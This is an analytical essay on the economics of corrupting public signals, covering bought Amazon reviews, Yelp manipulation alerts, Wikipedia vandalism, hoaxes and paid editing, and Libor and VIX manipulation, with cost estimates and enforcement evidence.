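Competition from outside an industry can change the payoff from fake reviews. *Competing with the Sharing Economy* found that where competition from Airbnb was stronger, hotels tended to use fake reviews less to attack one another, and expensive hotels used them more to promote themselves. One likely reason for the drop in attacks is that a guest who avoids one hotel may now book a flat instead of a rival hotel, so the attacker earns less from driving that guest away. Airbnb doesn't obviously change the effort of writing a review or the risk of getting caught, so this is a fairly good test of the effect of payoff alone. The results also suggest that a change in payoff can affect the type of cheating as well as the amount.

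Evidence from Yelp's public warnings complicates the hotel findings. Watson and colleagues studied 4,963 businesses that Yelp had publicly accused of trying to manipulate their reviews between 2012 and 2023. Chains made up 10.4 per cent of them, compared with 7.4 per cent of the roughly 150,000 businesses in a dataset that Yelp provides for research. If fear of damage to the whole chain kept chains honest, they should have made up a smaller share of the accused businesses than of the research dataset.

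The difference may come from the industries involved. Car dealers, movers and burger restaurants were the most common categories among the accused, and burger restaurants often belong to chains. Yelp also chose which businesses to accuse, using criteria it hasn't fully published. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that large organisations will stay out of a channel just because exposure would harm them more. The data did show the expected link with competition. Counties with accused businesses averaged 503 residents per square kilometre, compared with 148 for other counties on Yelp.

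Rounded ratings offer another way to isolate the effect of payoff. If a site rounds to the nearest half star, one more good review may be worth a great deal to a restaurant just below a cut-off and almost nothing to one just above it, although both pay the same price for a fake. If restaurants exploit this, unusually many should have averages just above the cut-offs. Finding no such cluster would count against precise, last-minute manipulation, but not against steady buying by owners who can't predict how the next genuine review will change their average.

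### What a bought review costs and returns

Most of this evidence comes from studies that infer fraud from patterns in reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) watched sellers buy fake reviews. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers, and identified about 1,500 of these sellers' products between October 2019 and June 2020. On an average day in 2020 they found 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests. That comes to about 13,000 requests a day, although sellers who posted in several groups inflate the total.

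The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a full refund from the seller through PayPal. About 15 per cent of the products also came with a cash commission, averaging $6.24. A seller who refunds a $25 purchase doesn't lose $25, because most of the money comes back as the proceeds of the sale. The real cost of the review is the cost of making the product plus what goes to Amazon, PayPal and the tax authorities:

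cost of one review = production cost + price × (Amazon's fee + PayPal's fee + sales tax)

The last term of the formula comes to $4.37 for a $25 product, based on an Amazon fee of 8 per cent, a PayPal fee of 2.9 per cent and an average sales tax of 6.56 per cent. The table shows how many extra genuine sales would pay for one review without a commission. The examples of products that cost $15 and $20 to make are from He et al., and the first row applies the same formula to a product that costs less to make.

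| Production cost of a $25 product | Cost of one bought review | Profit on a genuine sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | $11.87 | $15.50 | 0.8 |
| $15 | $19.37 | $8.00 | 2.4 |
| $20 | $24.37 | $3.00 | 8.1 |

The product that costs the least to make has the cheapest reviews and earns the most per sale, so its seller has by far the strongest reason to buy reviews. Adding the average commission raises the number of extra sales needed to cover the cost of a review of the $15 product from 2.4 to 3.2. A $100 product needs as many extra sales as a $10 one with the same percentage margin, because the price cancels out. Few expensive products appeared in the Facebook groups, and He and colleagues attribute this to the larger refunds. But larger profits per sale would offset the refunds, so a better explanation may be that a review of an expensive product brings in fewer extra sales.

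The return on a fake review is much less certain than its cost. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, average sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20, and reviews almost doubled from nearly six a week. Since every bought review involves a purchase, the reviewers themselves could account for the entire rise in sales, in which case the sellers lost money. But six reviews for every 16 sales is an implausibly high rate, and the sales figures would make more sense as daily averages.

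If the sales figures are daily, sales rose by about 28 units a week. Subtracting six purchases by paid reviewers leaves 22 genuine sales, or 3.7 for each bought review. For the $15 product, each review would then bring in about $29 in profit for a cost of $19. For the $20 product, it would bring in $11 for a cost of $24. These estimates are rough because they assume that sellers bought all the extra reviews and that those reviews caused all the extra sales.

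Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during their campaigns, so the second assumption needs checking. Amazon accidentally made a check possible in mid-March 2020, when it deleted an unusually large number of reviews. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting at about that time, and they got little benefit from the reviews they tried to buy. For comparison, He and colleagues used 1,307 products that had started recruiting at other times. The total number of reviews for those products rose by about 10 per cent more than for the 74.

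The outcome was Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The luckier products ended up with a rank about 31 per cent lower than the unlucky ones. He et al. report the same gap as 45.5 per cent because they measure how much higher the unlucky products' rank was. The deletions coincided with the first American lockdowns, when demand for many products changed abruptly. The model removes changes that affected all products alike, and tests using pretend deletion dates four weeks earlier and later showed no effect, but neither check can fully separate the effect of the deletions from that of the lockdowns.

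This experiment isolates the effect of reviews on sales, which is a large part of the seller's payoff. It does not show how many more sellers would cheat if that payoff doubled. It also does not show what share of Amazon's sellers are willing to cheat, because the sample is almost entirely products whose sellers were already recruiting.

### How quickly the gains faded

Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and started to fall about two weeks after recruiting began. The higher number of reviews and the better sales rank lasted more than a month. Once recruiting stopped, sales declined and ratings fell below where they had started. Two months after the campaign ended, more than 20 per cent of ratings were one-star among products that had been less than 60 days old when it started.

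A seller who wants to maintain the benefit therefore has to keep buying fake reviews. The median campaign lasted six days, but the average was 23, so some sellers continued much longer than others. Counting sellers would not capture this difference in effort.

Sellers typically bought fake reviews for products that were already established and well rated. The median product was about five months old and had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars when its seller first appeared in the groups, although earlier, unseen campaigns may have raised that rating. Only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon. Sales had usually been falling for several weeks before recruiting began, which fits Luca and Zervas's finding that restaurants cheat more after a setback. A recent setback may therefore be a better warning sign of fake reviews than a poor rating.

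### Penalties that arrive late

Amazon deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews on products that had recruited reviewers in the groups, compared with 23 per cent on other products. Deleted reviews had been visible for a mean of more than 100 days and a median of 53, and most campaigns had ended long before the deletions. The products kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting ended. Deletion cuts short the benefit of a fake review, but it is little penalty for a seller who has already made the sales.

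For 90 days, Yelp also shows visitors to a business's page an alert about suspicious or paid-for reviews. In an experiment by Watson and colleagues with 303 people, such an alert lowered participants' intention to choose a café from 4.84 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale. A business with an alert therefore loses customers as well as its fake reviews.

Yelp's warnings also came late. The ratings of accused businesses had begun to rise above those of other businesses nearly four years before the alert, and were about a third of a star too high six months before it. The excess disappeared as soon as the alert went up, and for the accused businesses as a whole it did not return in the following three years. A small excess did return in the last two quarters among businesses accused of suspicious activity rather than of paying for reviews. The alerts seem to have deterred further manipulation, though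 closer monitoring by Yelp could produce the same result.

Legal penalties are larger but rare. The US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid reviews on an online shop in February 2019, against a seller of weight-loss supplements on Amazon. Its 2024 rules ban paying for a review on condition that it is positive or negative. In an earlier crackdown, New York authorities fined 19 firms a total of $350,000, according to MetroMBA's *BU, Harvard Professors Publish Research on Fraudulent Yelp Reviews*. If the seller of the $15 product made $10 on each of 50 bought reviews, the profit would be $500. The average New York fine was about $18,400, so the expected fine would exceed that profit only if the chance of being fined were more than about 2.7 per cent. With thousands of requests a day, the real chance was probably far lower.

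Many sellers are also based where an American fine is harder to collect. He and colleagues could trace about 70 per cent of the products to sellers in American trademark records, and 84 per cent of those sellers were in mainland China. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. This fits the idea that sellers with little to lose from exposure buy most of the fake reviews, although well-known brands may use more private channels.

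### When more expensive cheating leads to more of it

Making fake reviews more expensive can lead some competing sellers to post more of them instead of fewer. Pu, Nian and colleagues (2022), in *Platform Policies and Sellers’ Competition in Agency Selling*, model a high-quality and a low-quality seller on the same platform. A stricter policy deters the high-quality seller from misrepresenting its product, but may lead the low-quality seller to do so more. Nian, Qiu and colleagues, in *Manipulation for Competition*, explain that both sellers use fake reviews to compete, so a higher cost changes the incentives of both. If the high-quality seller cuts back, each fake review may win the low-quality seller more customers than before, and this gain can exceed the increase in cost.

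The simple entry threshold treats each attacker's payoff as fixed, so it leaves out what attackers gain when their competitors quit. Enforcement should therefore work best where attackers don't compete with one another. Where they do, a forecaster should ask who will quit first and what the others will gain.

Pu and colleagues also find that a generous returns policy deters the low-quality seller in a wider range of conditions than a higher cost of cheating does. A customer who feels cheated can return the product, so the seller earns less from fake reviews even if the platform doesn't identify any of them.

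Models differ on which sellers cheat more. In *Seller Manipulation of Consumer Reviews under Competition*, only low-quality sellers forge reviews, because high-quality sellers have higher marginal costs. The table of production costs shows how that could happen on Amazon. If a better product costs more to make, its seller spends more on each bought review and earns less on each sale. A rule that reviewers must buy the product may therefore deter sellers of good products before it deters sellers of bad ones.

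Yasui reaches the opposite conclusion about quality. In his model, a better reputation raises the product's price, so sellers pay more in refunds for each review they buy. Sellers with poor reputations therefore buy more reviews. But among sellers with equal reputations, those with better products buy more, because they benefit more from a good reputation later. A stricter filter protects gullible customers but can make ratings less informative for customers who allow for fakes.

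The rise in one-star reviews after the Amazon campaigns counts against the more favourable view of sellers who buy fake reviews, especially as new products fared worst. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some customers may have left one star to correct a rating they thought was inflated. Testing Yasui's model would require a measure of quality that doesn't come from customers, such as laboratory tests.

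### Purchase requirements and cheap text

A purchase requirement also affects whom sellers attack. To post a fake complaint about a rival's $25 product, a seller would have to refund the buyer without receiving the proceeds of the sale. With sales tax and PayPal's fee, this would cost $27.37, compared with $19.37 for a fake positive review of the seller's own product that costs $15 to make. The $8 difference is too small to explain why fake negative reviews would be rare on Amazon.

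The payoff probably matters more than the effort. He and colleagues point out that customers who abandon one product may spread across many others. A hotel with a single nearby competitor can expect to win a larger share of the customers it drives away from that competitor. This is only a prediction for Amazon, because groups where sellers ask for positive reviews provide little evidence about attacks on rivals.

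Requiring a purchase also limits how much sellers can save by using AI. Most sellers in the Facebook groups paid reviewers nothing beyond the refund. A language model could write the review but couldn't make the purchase, so a review of the $15 product would still cost about $19. On an open site, where no purchase is required, the writing can be most of the cost. Mayzlin and colleagues mention people who advertised hotel reviews on Fiverr for $5 each.

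In the earlier example of such a batch, the entry threshold would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 if the text cost nothing, and the remaining $1,000 would reflect only the fear of exposure. Halving the threshold would bring in as many potential attackers as doubling the site's influence, provided the site's filter caught the new reviews as often as the old ones. Like reviews on an open site, votes on public AI leaderboards don't require a purchase.

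## What vandalism and paid editing on Wikipedia show

Most people who damage Wikipedia earn nothing from it, so Wikipedia is a harder test than review sites for the idea that payoff drives poisoning. Anyone can edit most articles without paying, registering or waiting for approval, and readers see the edit at once. Wikipedia also keeps every earlier version of an article public, so researchers can count much of the damage directly.

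### How much damage there is and who sees it

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, examined edits to the English Wikipedia from September 2002 to October 2006. They counted a version of an article as damaged if somebody later restored an earlier version and either left a comment about vandalism or used an anti-vandalism tool. About 5 per cent of 57.6 million versions met this test. Judges who checked a sample found that the test caught 62 per cent of the damaged versions and that 77 per cent of the versions it flagged were actually damaged. Correcting for both errors gives about 6.4 per cent, which still excludes damage that nobody repaired.

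Of an estimated 51 billion views, only 188 million, or 0.37 per cent, showed a damaged article. Editors repaired 42 per cent of incidents within a single view, but 11 per cent lasted for more than 100 views. The average incident lasted for about 90 views, so that 11 per cent must account for nearly half of all damaged views, and probably more. In the worst incident, somebody deleted all the text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and 120,000 views. The article had many readers, but people edited it only about once every 19 days.

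Later figures are similar, though they measure slightly different things. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published an editor's study that found a median time of four minutes to correct vandalism. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured reversals of all kinds on the English Wikipedia in 2021 and 2022, and found that roughly 35 per cent took more than half an hour. On Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia, editors reversed 7.9 per cent of 4.2 million changes, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025). The rate ranged from 3.7 per cent for Swedish to 19 per cent for English. Reversals include honest disagreements, so these aren't rates of vandalism.

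Little of the early damage had an obvious commercial purpose. Priedhorsky and colleagues classified 308 incidents and found that 53 per cent contained nonsense, 28 per cent something offensive, 20 per cent false information and 9 per cent advertising or useless links.

The attack condition can accommodate this. A vandal's edit takes seconds and works immediately, and the usual penalty is a blocked account, so even slight amusement is enough of a motive. But amusement can explain almost any attack after the fact, so the explanation needs a test. If vandals have little to gain, making vandalism slightly harder or riskier should deter many of them.

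There is some evidence that faster repair and closer checking reduced the damage readers saw on Wikipedia and the number of hoaxes. The share of damaged views fell sharply after June 2006, when automatic repair programs came into wide use and shortened the time a vandal could expect readers to see the damage. Most of Wikipedia's listed hoaxes date from 2005 to 2007, and the number fell from 2008, just after volunteers began checking every new article. However, general activity on the site peaked at around the same time, so the checks may not explain the whole decline.

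### Whether vandals follow readers

Vandalism could increase with readership for two reasons. The first is exposure. A page with ten times as many readers has ten times as many potential vandals, which alone should produce about ten times as much vandalism. The second is that vandals may enjoy a large audience. If they do, each vandal's payoff also rises with readership, and vandalism should grow faster than readership. In the notation used earlier, multiplying readership by s multiplies the number of vandals by s through exposure alone, and by s × sᵃ if payoffs also grow in proportion to the audience.

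Wikipedia's early growth looks more like the second pattern. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimate that an average article's readership grew by around 50 per cent a year between mid-2004 and early 2007. Until mid-2006, the chance that a view showed damage rose by roughly 80 per cent a year, after allowing for changes in how editors described their repairs. Individual incidents lasted about as long as before, so the number of damaging edits must have grown faster than readership. But Wikipedia was also becoming famous for being easy to vandalise, and the comedian Stephen Colbert gave humorous lessons in how to do it. This publicity could have caused the same growth in damaging edits even if vandals didn't care how many people read a particular page.

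Comparing individual pages should show how stakes affect vandalism, but the evidence is thin. The *Obama article study*, by Wikipedia's Counter-Vandalism Unit, recorded edits by unregistered users to Barack Obama's article in early 2007. On February 10, when he announced his run for president, 15 of 16 such edits were unhelpful. On March 5, when there was no comparable announcement, 12 of 19 were unhelpful, so the news may not explain the high share on February 10. Administrators had restricted editing for much of the time in between, so the number of edits on a given day depended heavily on whether unregistered users could edit at all.

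The same problem affects popular pages in general. The Community Data Science Collective's *Page Protection Software and Dataset* notes that many of the most viewed pages are protected, including every featured article while it is on the site's front page. Depending on the type of protection, only administrators or only people with a history of good edits can edit the page. Little vandalism on a featured article today is therefore poor evidence that few people wanted to vandalise it.

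In *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023) studied 83 hoaxes, which are whole articles about invented subjects. For each hoax, they compared the week before its creation with the week after, measuring traffic to the articles it linked to, and did the same for genuine articles created on the same day. For 75 of the 83 hoaxes, a larger share of this traffic came before creation than was typical for the genuine articles. If traffic around a genuine article were equal in both weeks, the average difference would mean that traffic around a hoax was about 28 per cent higher in the week before its creation than in the week after.

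This suggests that attention to a topic encourages people to invent things about it. However, the measure would also be positive if hoaxes appeared at ordinary times and traffic to their topics then fell. The list is unusual too, because it includes only hoaxes that went undetected for more than a month or received press coverage.

The clearest sign of deliberate interest in popular pages comes from a copy of Wikipedia where vandals and patrols hardly matter. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) compared Russian Wikipedia with a separate edition whose editors had copied its articles and changed about 1.75 per cent of them. Those pages drew 14.2 per cent of Russian Wikipedia's views, about eight times their share of the articles. Exposure can't explain the pattern, because these editors weren't passing readers who happened to see an edit button. They may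 simply have chosen politically sensitive subjects, which tend to be popular, but those are also the subjects where a government or its supporters have most to gain.

So exposure can explain most of what is known about casual vandalism, while people with an agenda seem to choose pages because of their readers. A researcher could separate the two effects better by comparing damaging edits per view on unprotected pages before and after a sudden rise in traffic.

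### What the surviving hoaxes have in common

Hoaxes also show how much effort people will put into false input without being paid. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged and deleted as hoaxes. Editors flagged 90 per cent of them within an hour of a volunteer's first check, but one in a hundred lasted more than a year.

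Only 8 per cent of hoaxes survived their first day, but half of those lasted at least another month and 18 per cent at least another year. Hoaxes that lasted a week had a median of three views a day. Still, 24 hoaxes received more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them.

Kumar and colleagues called a hoax successful if it passed the first check, lasted at least a month and had at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that failed the first check and with genuine articles created on the same days.

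| | Genuine articles | Failed hoaxes | Successful hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 105 | 134 |
| Average share of plain, unformatted text | 58% | 92% | 71% |
| Median links to other articles | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Title already mentioned in another article | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Author registered within the previous hour | 3% | 60% | 25% |

The successful hoaxes were longer and looked more like real articles, and their creators had more often opened an account in advance. Some hoaxers also seem to have planted supporting evidence. In 24 per cent of the successful cases, another article first mentioned the invented subject less than an hour before the hoax appeared. Unregistered users added 45 per cent of the first mentions, compared with 19 per cent for genuine articles, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers.

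Most attackers without a financial motive are careless, but a few will do professional-quality work as a joke, so a forecaster can't assume that such an attacker will be careless.

### Edits with something to gain

Wikipedia allows people to edit for pay if they say who is paying them, but public relations firms have repeatedly edited for clients in secret. In 2011 volunteers found that Bell Pottinger, a London firm, had used at least ten accounts to edit more than 100 pages, according to The Wikipedian's *How to Stop the Next Bell Pottinger*. The edits added praise for clients and removed criticism.

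Wiki-PR, an American company exposed in 2013, sold the service on a larger scale. The Wikipedian's *Wiki-PR's Case Study in Worst Practices and What Comes Next*, by a consultant who discloses his paid work, put the number of deceptive accounts at several hundred. Press reports at the time gave prices of about $500 to $1,000 for an article and $50 a month to maintain it. A client who paid $1,000 for an article with an even chance of surviving would break even if a surviving article was worth $2,000, not counting the embarrassment of getting caught. Many small companies could plausibly expect that much from a page near the top of the search results for their name.

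The Orangemoody case of 2015, named after the first account investigators identified, combined paid editing with extortion. Its operators looked through drafts that Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected, contacted the businesses and artists described in them, and offered to get the drafts published for a fee. They later asked for more money, in one example $30 a month, to protect the article from deletion. Volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles.

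Orangemoody could find victims easily because the rejected drafts showed who wanted an article and couldn't get one. A forecaster should check whether a channel makes similar targets public, such as restaurants that have just lost half a star.

Political editing brings a different kind of benefit, which often depends on a date. In the day before John McCain named Sarah Palin as his running mate in August 2008, one account made about 30 mostly flattering changes to her article. The New York Times reported that the account's owner was a volunteer for McCain's campaign. Palin's article had few readers before the announcement, but this editor seems to have known that more were coming. A vandal who wanted exposure would have edited the article once they arrived. Other political edits are not tied to a date. In 2005, staff of Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts congressman, replaced his article with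 a biography from his office that left out his broken promise to serve only four terms. He was not up for election for more than a year.

In the most recent large case, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported in January 2026 that Portland Communications, another London public relations firm, had hired middlemen to edit pages secretly for its clients. The Bureau's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* lists the beneficiaries as the state of Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a billion-dollar philanthropy project. That project was AGRA, which promotes industrial farming in Africa with support from the Gates Foundation. *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, adds that the Bureau traced a network of 26 accounts that one person controlled,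 and that Wikipedia reversed the edits after the violations came to light.

Portland denies the claims. The Jerusalem Post quotes a Portland spokesperson as saying that the company "does not have a relationship with the firm mentioned" and strictly follows the guidelines of all social media platforms. But former employees told the Bureau that the question inside Portland was "how we could keep doing it without getting caught".

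If the former employees are right, the risk of exposure changed how the firm edited Wikipedia but did not stop it. An established firm has a reputation to protect, and Bell Pottinger's own Wikipedia article soon consisted largely of its editing scandal. A middleman with 26 disposable accounts has much less to lose. In terms of the attack condition, the client's payoff stays the same while the penalty shifts to the middleman, whom it barely affects.

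### More attempts or better ones

Vandals put very little effort into each edit. *VEWS* (2015), which describes a system for spotting vandals early, found that they edited faster than ordinary users. Only 8.5 per cent of vandals had edited any page where editors discuss their work, compared with 51 per cent of ordinary users. In the known cases, by contrast, paid editors wrote whole articles, ran many accounts and sometimes worked through intermediaries.

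They have a strong reason to take this trouble because edits can be reversed, and anyone who gains from reaching readers does far better by making one edit last than by making a second. Suppose an article has 100 views a day. A crude edit that lasts four minutes will reach about 0.3 readers on average, while a careful one that lasts 30 days will reach 3,000. Someone relying on crude edits would need about 10,800 of them to reach as many people, and would lose the account long before that.

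This also affects the form of the edits. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, says in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them. Something similar happens in articles about cryptocurrencies, where many editors may own the currency they describe. *Wikipedia and Digital Currencies* (2019) found that editors reversed each other's edits on these pages more often than the 8 per cent typical of Wikipedia, but reported only 0.5 per cent of edits as vandalism. Editors seem to have argued over wording far more than they vandalised pages, although some of those arguments were surely sincere.

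Higher payoffs also bring some low-effort attempts. If 9 per cent of the 2.1 million incidents before November 2006 contained spam, there were about 190,000 spam incidents, far more than the number of paid articles in any exposed case. Spammers can make so many attempts because adding a link takes almost no effort, and a few links will survive on pages that nobody watches.

Based on the available evidence, a larger payoff mainly improves the quality of attempts to manipulate Wikipedia, and most attempts come from people with no money at stake. A forecaster who counted only edits would therefore see bored schoolchildren as the main problem, but would give much more weight to the public relations industry after counting the hours and money spent on each edit.

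### The edits nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from attackers who were caught at least once. Priedhorsky and colleagues could count damage only if somebody had repaired it, and Kumar and colleagues could study hoaxes only if somebody had flagged them, so skilled edits are the most likely to be missing from the data.

This objection deserves to be taken seriously. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, people saw a hoax beside a genuine article and had to pick the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A computer program that also considered the author's history got 86 per cent. When it was run over Wikipedia's whole history, the program found hoaxes that no editor had noticed. General tools also miss some paid work. *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* (2020) describes a purpose-built detector that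 found secretly paid articles better than the scoring system Wikipedia used for damaging edits. But such a detector learns from editors who have already been caught, so it may be poor at recognising those who work differently.

If this bias hides the best paid edits, paid editing is even more skilful and longer-lasting than it looks, which strengthens the finding that payoff raises quality. The finding that payoff brings relatively few attempts is much less secure, because nobody knows how many successful edits are missing.

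Investigations that start from the seller can reduce the problem, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a bad edit. The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports that in 2020 French Wikipedians posed as customers of paid editing firms and shut down more than 200 accounts. They believed that 80 of the accounts belonged to several public relations firms. The Bureau also had former employees as sources for its account of a network, but Wikipedia had eventually banned that network on suspicion of paid editing. The ban is mildly reassuring about the volunteers' ability to detect paid editing, although a reporter can trace a banned network more easily than one that nobody suspects.

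Comparing two separate investigations can also give an estimate of the total number of paid accounts, including those both missed. Suppose volunteers identify 100 paid accounts from their edits, undercover customers identify 50, and 20 are on both lists. The volunteers then found 40 per cent of the accounts that the customers found. If they found the same share of all paid accounts, there are about 250 in total. Biologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low if some accounts are hard to find by either route, such as those of an editor who works for one discreet client and never advertises.

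### What carries over to other channels

A forecaster should expect a steady level of pointless damage on any channel where contributing is free, anonymous and immediately visible, with the level depending on how many people visit. Judging by Wikipedia's figures, it might be something like 5 to 8 per cent of contributions, with wide variation between languages and subjects. Such damage should be much rarer where contributors can't see the result, because a vandal who gives a false answer on a feedback form has no audience, unlike one who writes an obscenity on a famous person's page.

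Poisoning attempts that have a payoff need a separate estimate, and for these the least watched parts of a channel deserve the most attention. Editors interviewed for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) thought the main article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine was in good condition because so many people were watching it. They were more worried about less prominent articles, such as those on battles still in progress. An attacker's best target is a page that has few editors but is read by the people the attacker wants to influence, such as a company's page or a minor politician's biography.

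Most channels also lack the defences that keep Wikipedia's damage low, such as a large supply of volunteer labour. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that judging an edit takes about 30 seconds and that people made 280,000 edits a day. Checking each edit once would take about 2,300 hours a day, or nearly 300 people working full time. Volunteers do this because they care about the encyclopedia, and few people care as much about a shop's star ratings.

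Because Wikipedia's edit histories are public, an attacker has more to lose from being detected. Once volunteers suspect an account, anyone can look up its other edits, so one careless edit can expose many that were better disguised. On a review site, usually only the company can link accounts in this way, and it may prefer not to publish what it finds.

Reversing an edit also takes little effort on Wikipedia, where an editor can restore an earlier version with a few clicks. The reviews that Amazon deleted had a median life of 53 days, compared with four minutes for Wikipedia's vandalism in the 2009 study. That difference should affect the number of attackers as well as the harm they do. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of lasting long enough to benefit the attacker on a patrolled channel and a 50 per cent chance on an unpatrolled one, the entry threshold on the unpatrolled channel is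 a tenth as high. With a tail exponent of 1, ten times as many people would then be above it. Wikipedia's record of paid editing therefore probably underestimates the attacks that an open, unpatrolled channel with similar payoffs would attract.

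## What financial benchmarks and prediction markets show

Forecasters have to guess what a successful edit is worth to most of Wikipedia's attackers. In financial markets, they can often calculate the payoff by multiplying the size of a trader's bet on a published number by the amount the number moves. Regulators have also obtained traders' messages, and some betting sites publicly record every trade, so researchers can sometimes compare what people stood to gain with what they did.

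### How banks set Libor

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was a daily estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. By 2007, more than $300 trillion of contracts referred to it, according to *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014).

Around 11 o'clock each weekday morning, the British Bankers' Association asked a panel of banks what rate they could borrow at. The banks did not have to base their answers on actual loans. The association discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest, so with a panel of 16 banks the middle eight answers set the rate.

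A bank in the middle group that raised its answer by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) therefore raised Libor by an eighth of a basis point. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, report that Deutsche Bank calculated that, as of September 2008, it could gain or lose up to €68 million for each basis point that Libor moved. For a bank with that much at stake, a lie of one basis point would have been worth up to €8.5 million. Exaggerating more soon had no further effect, because the association discarded answers that were too high or too low.

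The $300 trillion is a poor measure of what anyone stood to gain by moving the rate. One basis point on that sum is $30 billion a year, but the gains were matched by other parties' losses, and a bank whose contracts cancelled out gained nothing. A bank's payoff depended on its net position, which could favour a high rate one month and a low one the next.

Barclays traders asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's Libor answers to raise them at some times and lower them at others. In a February 2006 message that Youle quotes, a trader wanted the three-month rate to stay low for the next three settings, after which the submitter should "go crazy with raising 3M Libor". A trader could make such a request in one message, and the submitter faced no fixed penalty for granting it.

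### Whether submissions followed exposure

Banks also had a reason to lie that was unrelated to their contracts. During the financial crisis, a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs looked weak. In November 2007, Barclays staff believed that 5.50 per cent was the right submission for one type of loan, but agreed to submit 5.30 per cent to match another bank. A bank with this motive only needs its own submission to look low, whether or not Libor moves.

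Youle devised a test to separate the two motives. A bank that wants to move Libor has no reason to go past the point where the association would discard its answer, so its answers should cluster around the fourth-lowest or fourth-highest of the other banks' answers, whereas a bank that only wants to look healthy has no particular reason to stop there. Youle compared the real answers with those a statistical model predicted from long-run similarities between the banks. The real answers clustered much more than the model predicted, and the clustering continued after the worst of the crisis. This suggests that the practice extended beyond the handful of traders whose messages regulators published.

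Gandhi and colleagues looked for a direct link between banks' exposure to Libor and the rates they submitted. Banks don't publish this exposure, so the researchers estimated it from share prices. If a bank's shares tend to rise when Libor rises, the bank probably gains from a higher rate. Between 2001 and 2012, a bank whose exposure was one standard deviation greater submitted rates averaging 0.07 basis points higher over the following month. The link was stronger for the three-month dollar rate, which had the most derivatives tied to it and therefore offered the largest gains.

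An increase of 0.07 basis points in one bank's answer, averaged with seven others, would move Libor by less than a hundredth of a basis point, but even that would be worth about €600,000 to a bank with Deutsche Bank's exposure. The 0.07 figure is also an average over all days, so a bank that shifted its answer by a full basis point on seven days in a hundred and answered truthfully on the rest would produce the same result. The messages from Barclays fit occasional requests of this kind better than constant slight slanting. Errors in the exposure estimates probably also make the measured link weaker than the real one.

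The link disappeared after 2010, both for banks that regulators later fined and for those they didn't. The method of calculating Libor didn't change until 2013, so a better formula can't be the reason. Investigations had intensified in 2010 and 2011, which raised the chance of getting caught, and the eventual fines approached $9 billion. In the attack condition, the expected penalty rose while the opportunity to profit remained. This is some of the best evidence that enforcement alone can stop people from corrupting a signal, though two years is a short period to judge from.

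It is less clear that the fines would have deterred banks that doubted they would be caught. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the five most heavily penalised banks gained $4.15 billion in market value from their own manipulation up to 2010, while the five largest fines totalled about $7.8 billion. Leaving aside lawsuits and lost reputation, the banks would have expected to profit from manipulation unless they put their chance of getting caught above 53 per cent, and before the investigations they had little reason to think it was near that high.

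The same banks gained another $11.2 billion from manipulation by other banks. Banks with similar positions all profited when any of them moved the rate, whereas restaurants that buy reviews to reach the top of a list reduce one another's gains. A forecaster should check whether the likely attackers want to move the signal in the same direction, because if they do, extra attackers won't reduce the others' gains.

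### A small market that settles a larger one

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the American stock market to fluctuate over the next month. The exchange operator Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Traders can also buy futures and options on the VIX itself, which pay out according to a settlement value set by a special auction of S&P 500 options. Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017) cites an estimate that the VIX futures outstanding at settlement were on average 5.7 times the size of the S&P options traded in the auction.

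Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P options jumped at the moment of settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options that the VIX calculation uses. These options would pay nothing at the current level of the share index. The jump was larger for options with more influence on the VIX, including where that influence changes abruptly from one option to the next.

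Cboe rejects the accusation. According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, the exchange says that traders whose VIX futures are about to expire buy S&P options to replace them. Such traders would naturally choose the options that the VIX formula uses, so their purchases could explain much of the pattern. Griffin and Shams tested this explanation in several ways, including a comparison with a similar European contract that settles by a different procedure, and concluded that the evidence fitted manipulation better. The European comparison is persuasive because traders there presumably have as much reason to replace expiring contracts. Still, we can't infer anyone's intentions from trading volumes, whereas in the Libor case several banks admitted what they had done.

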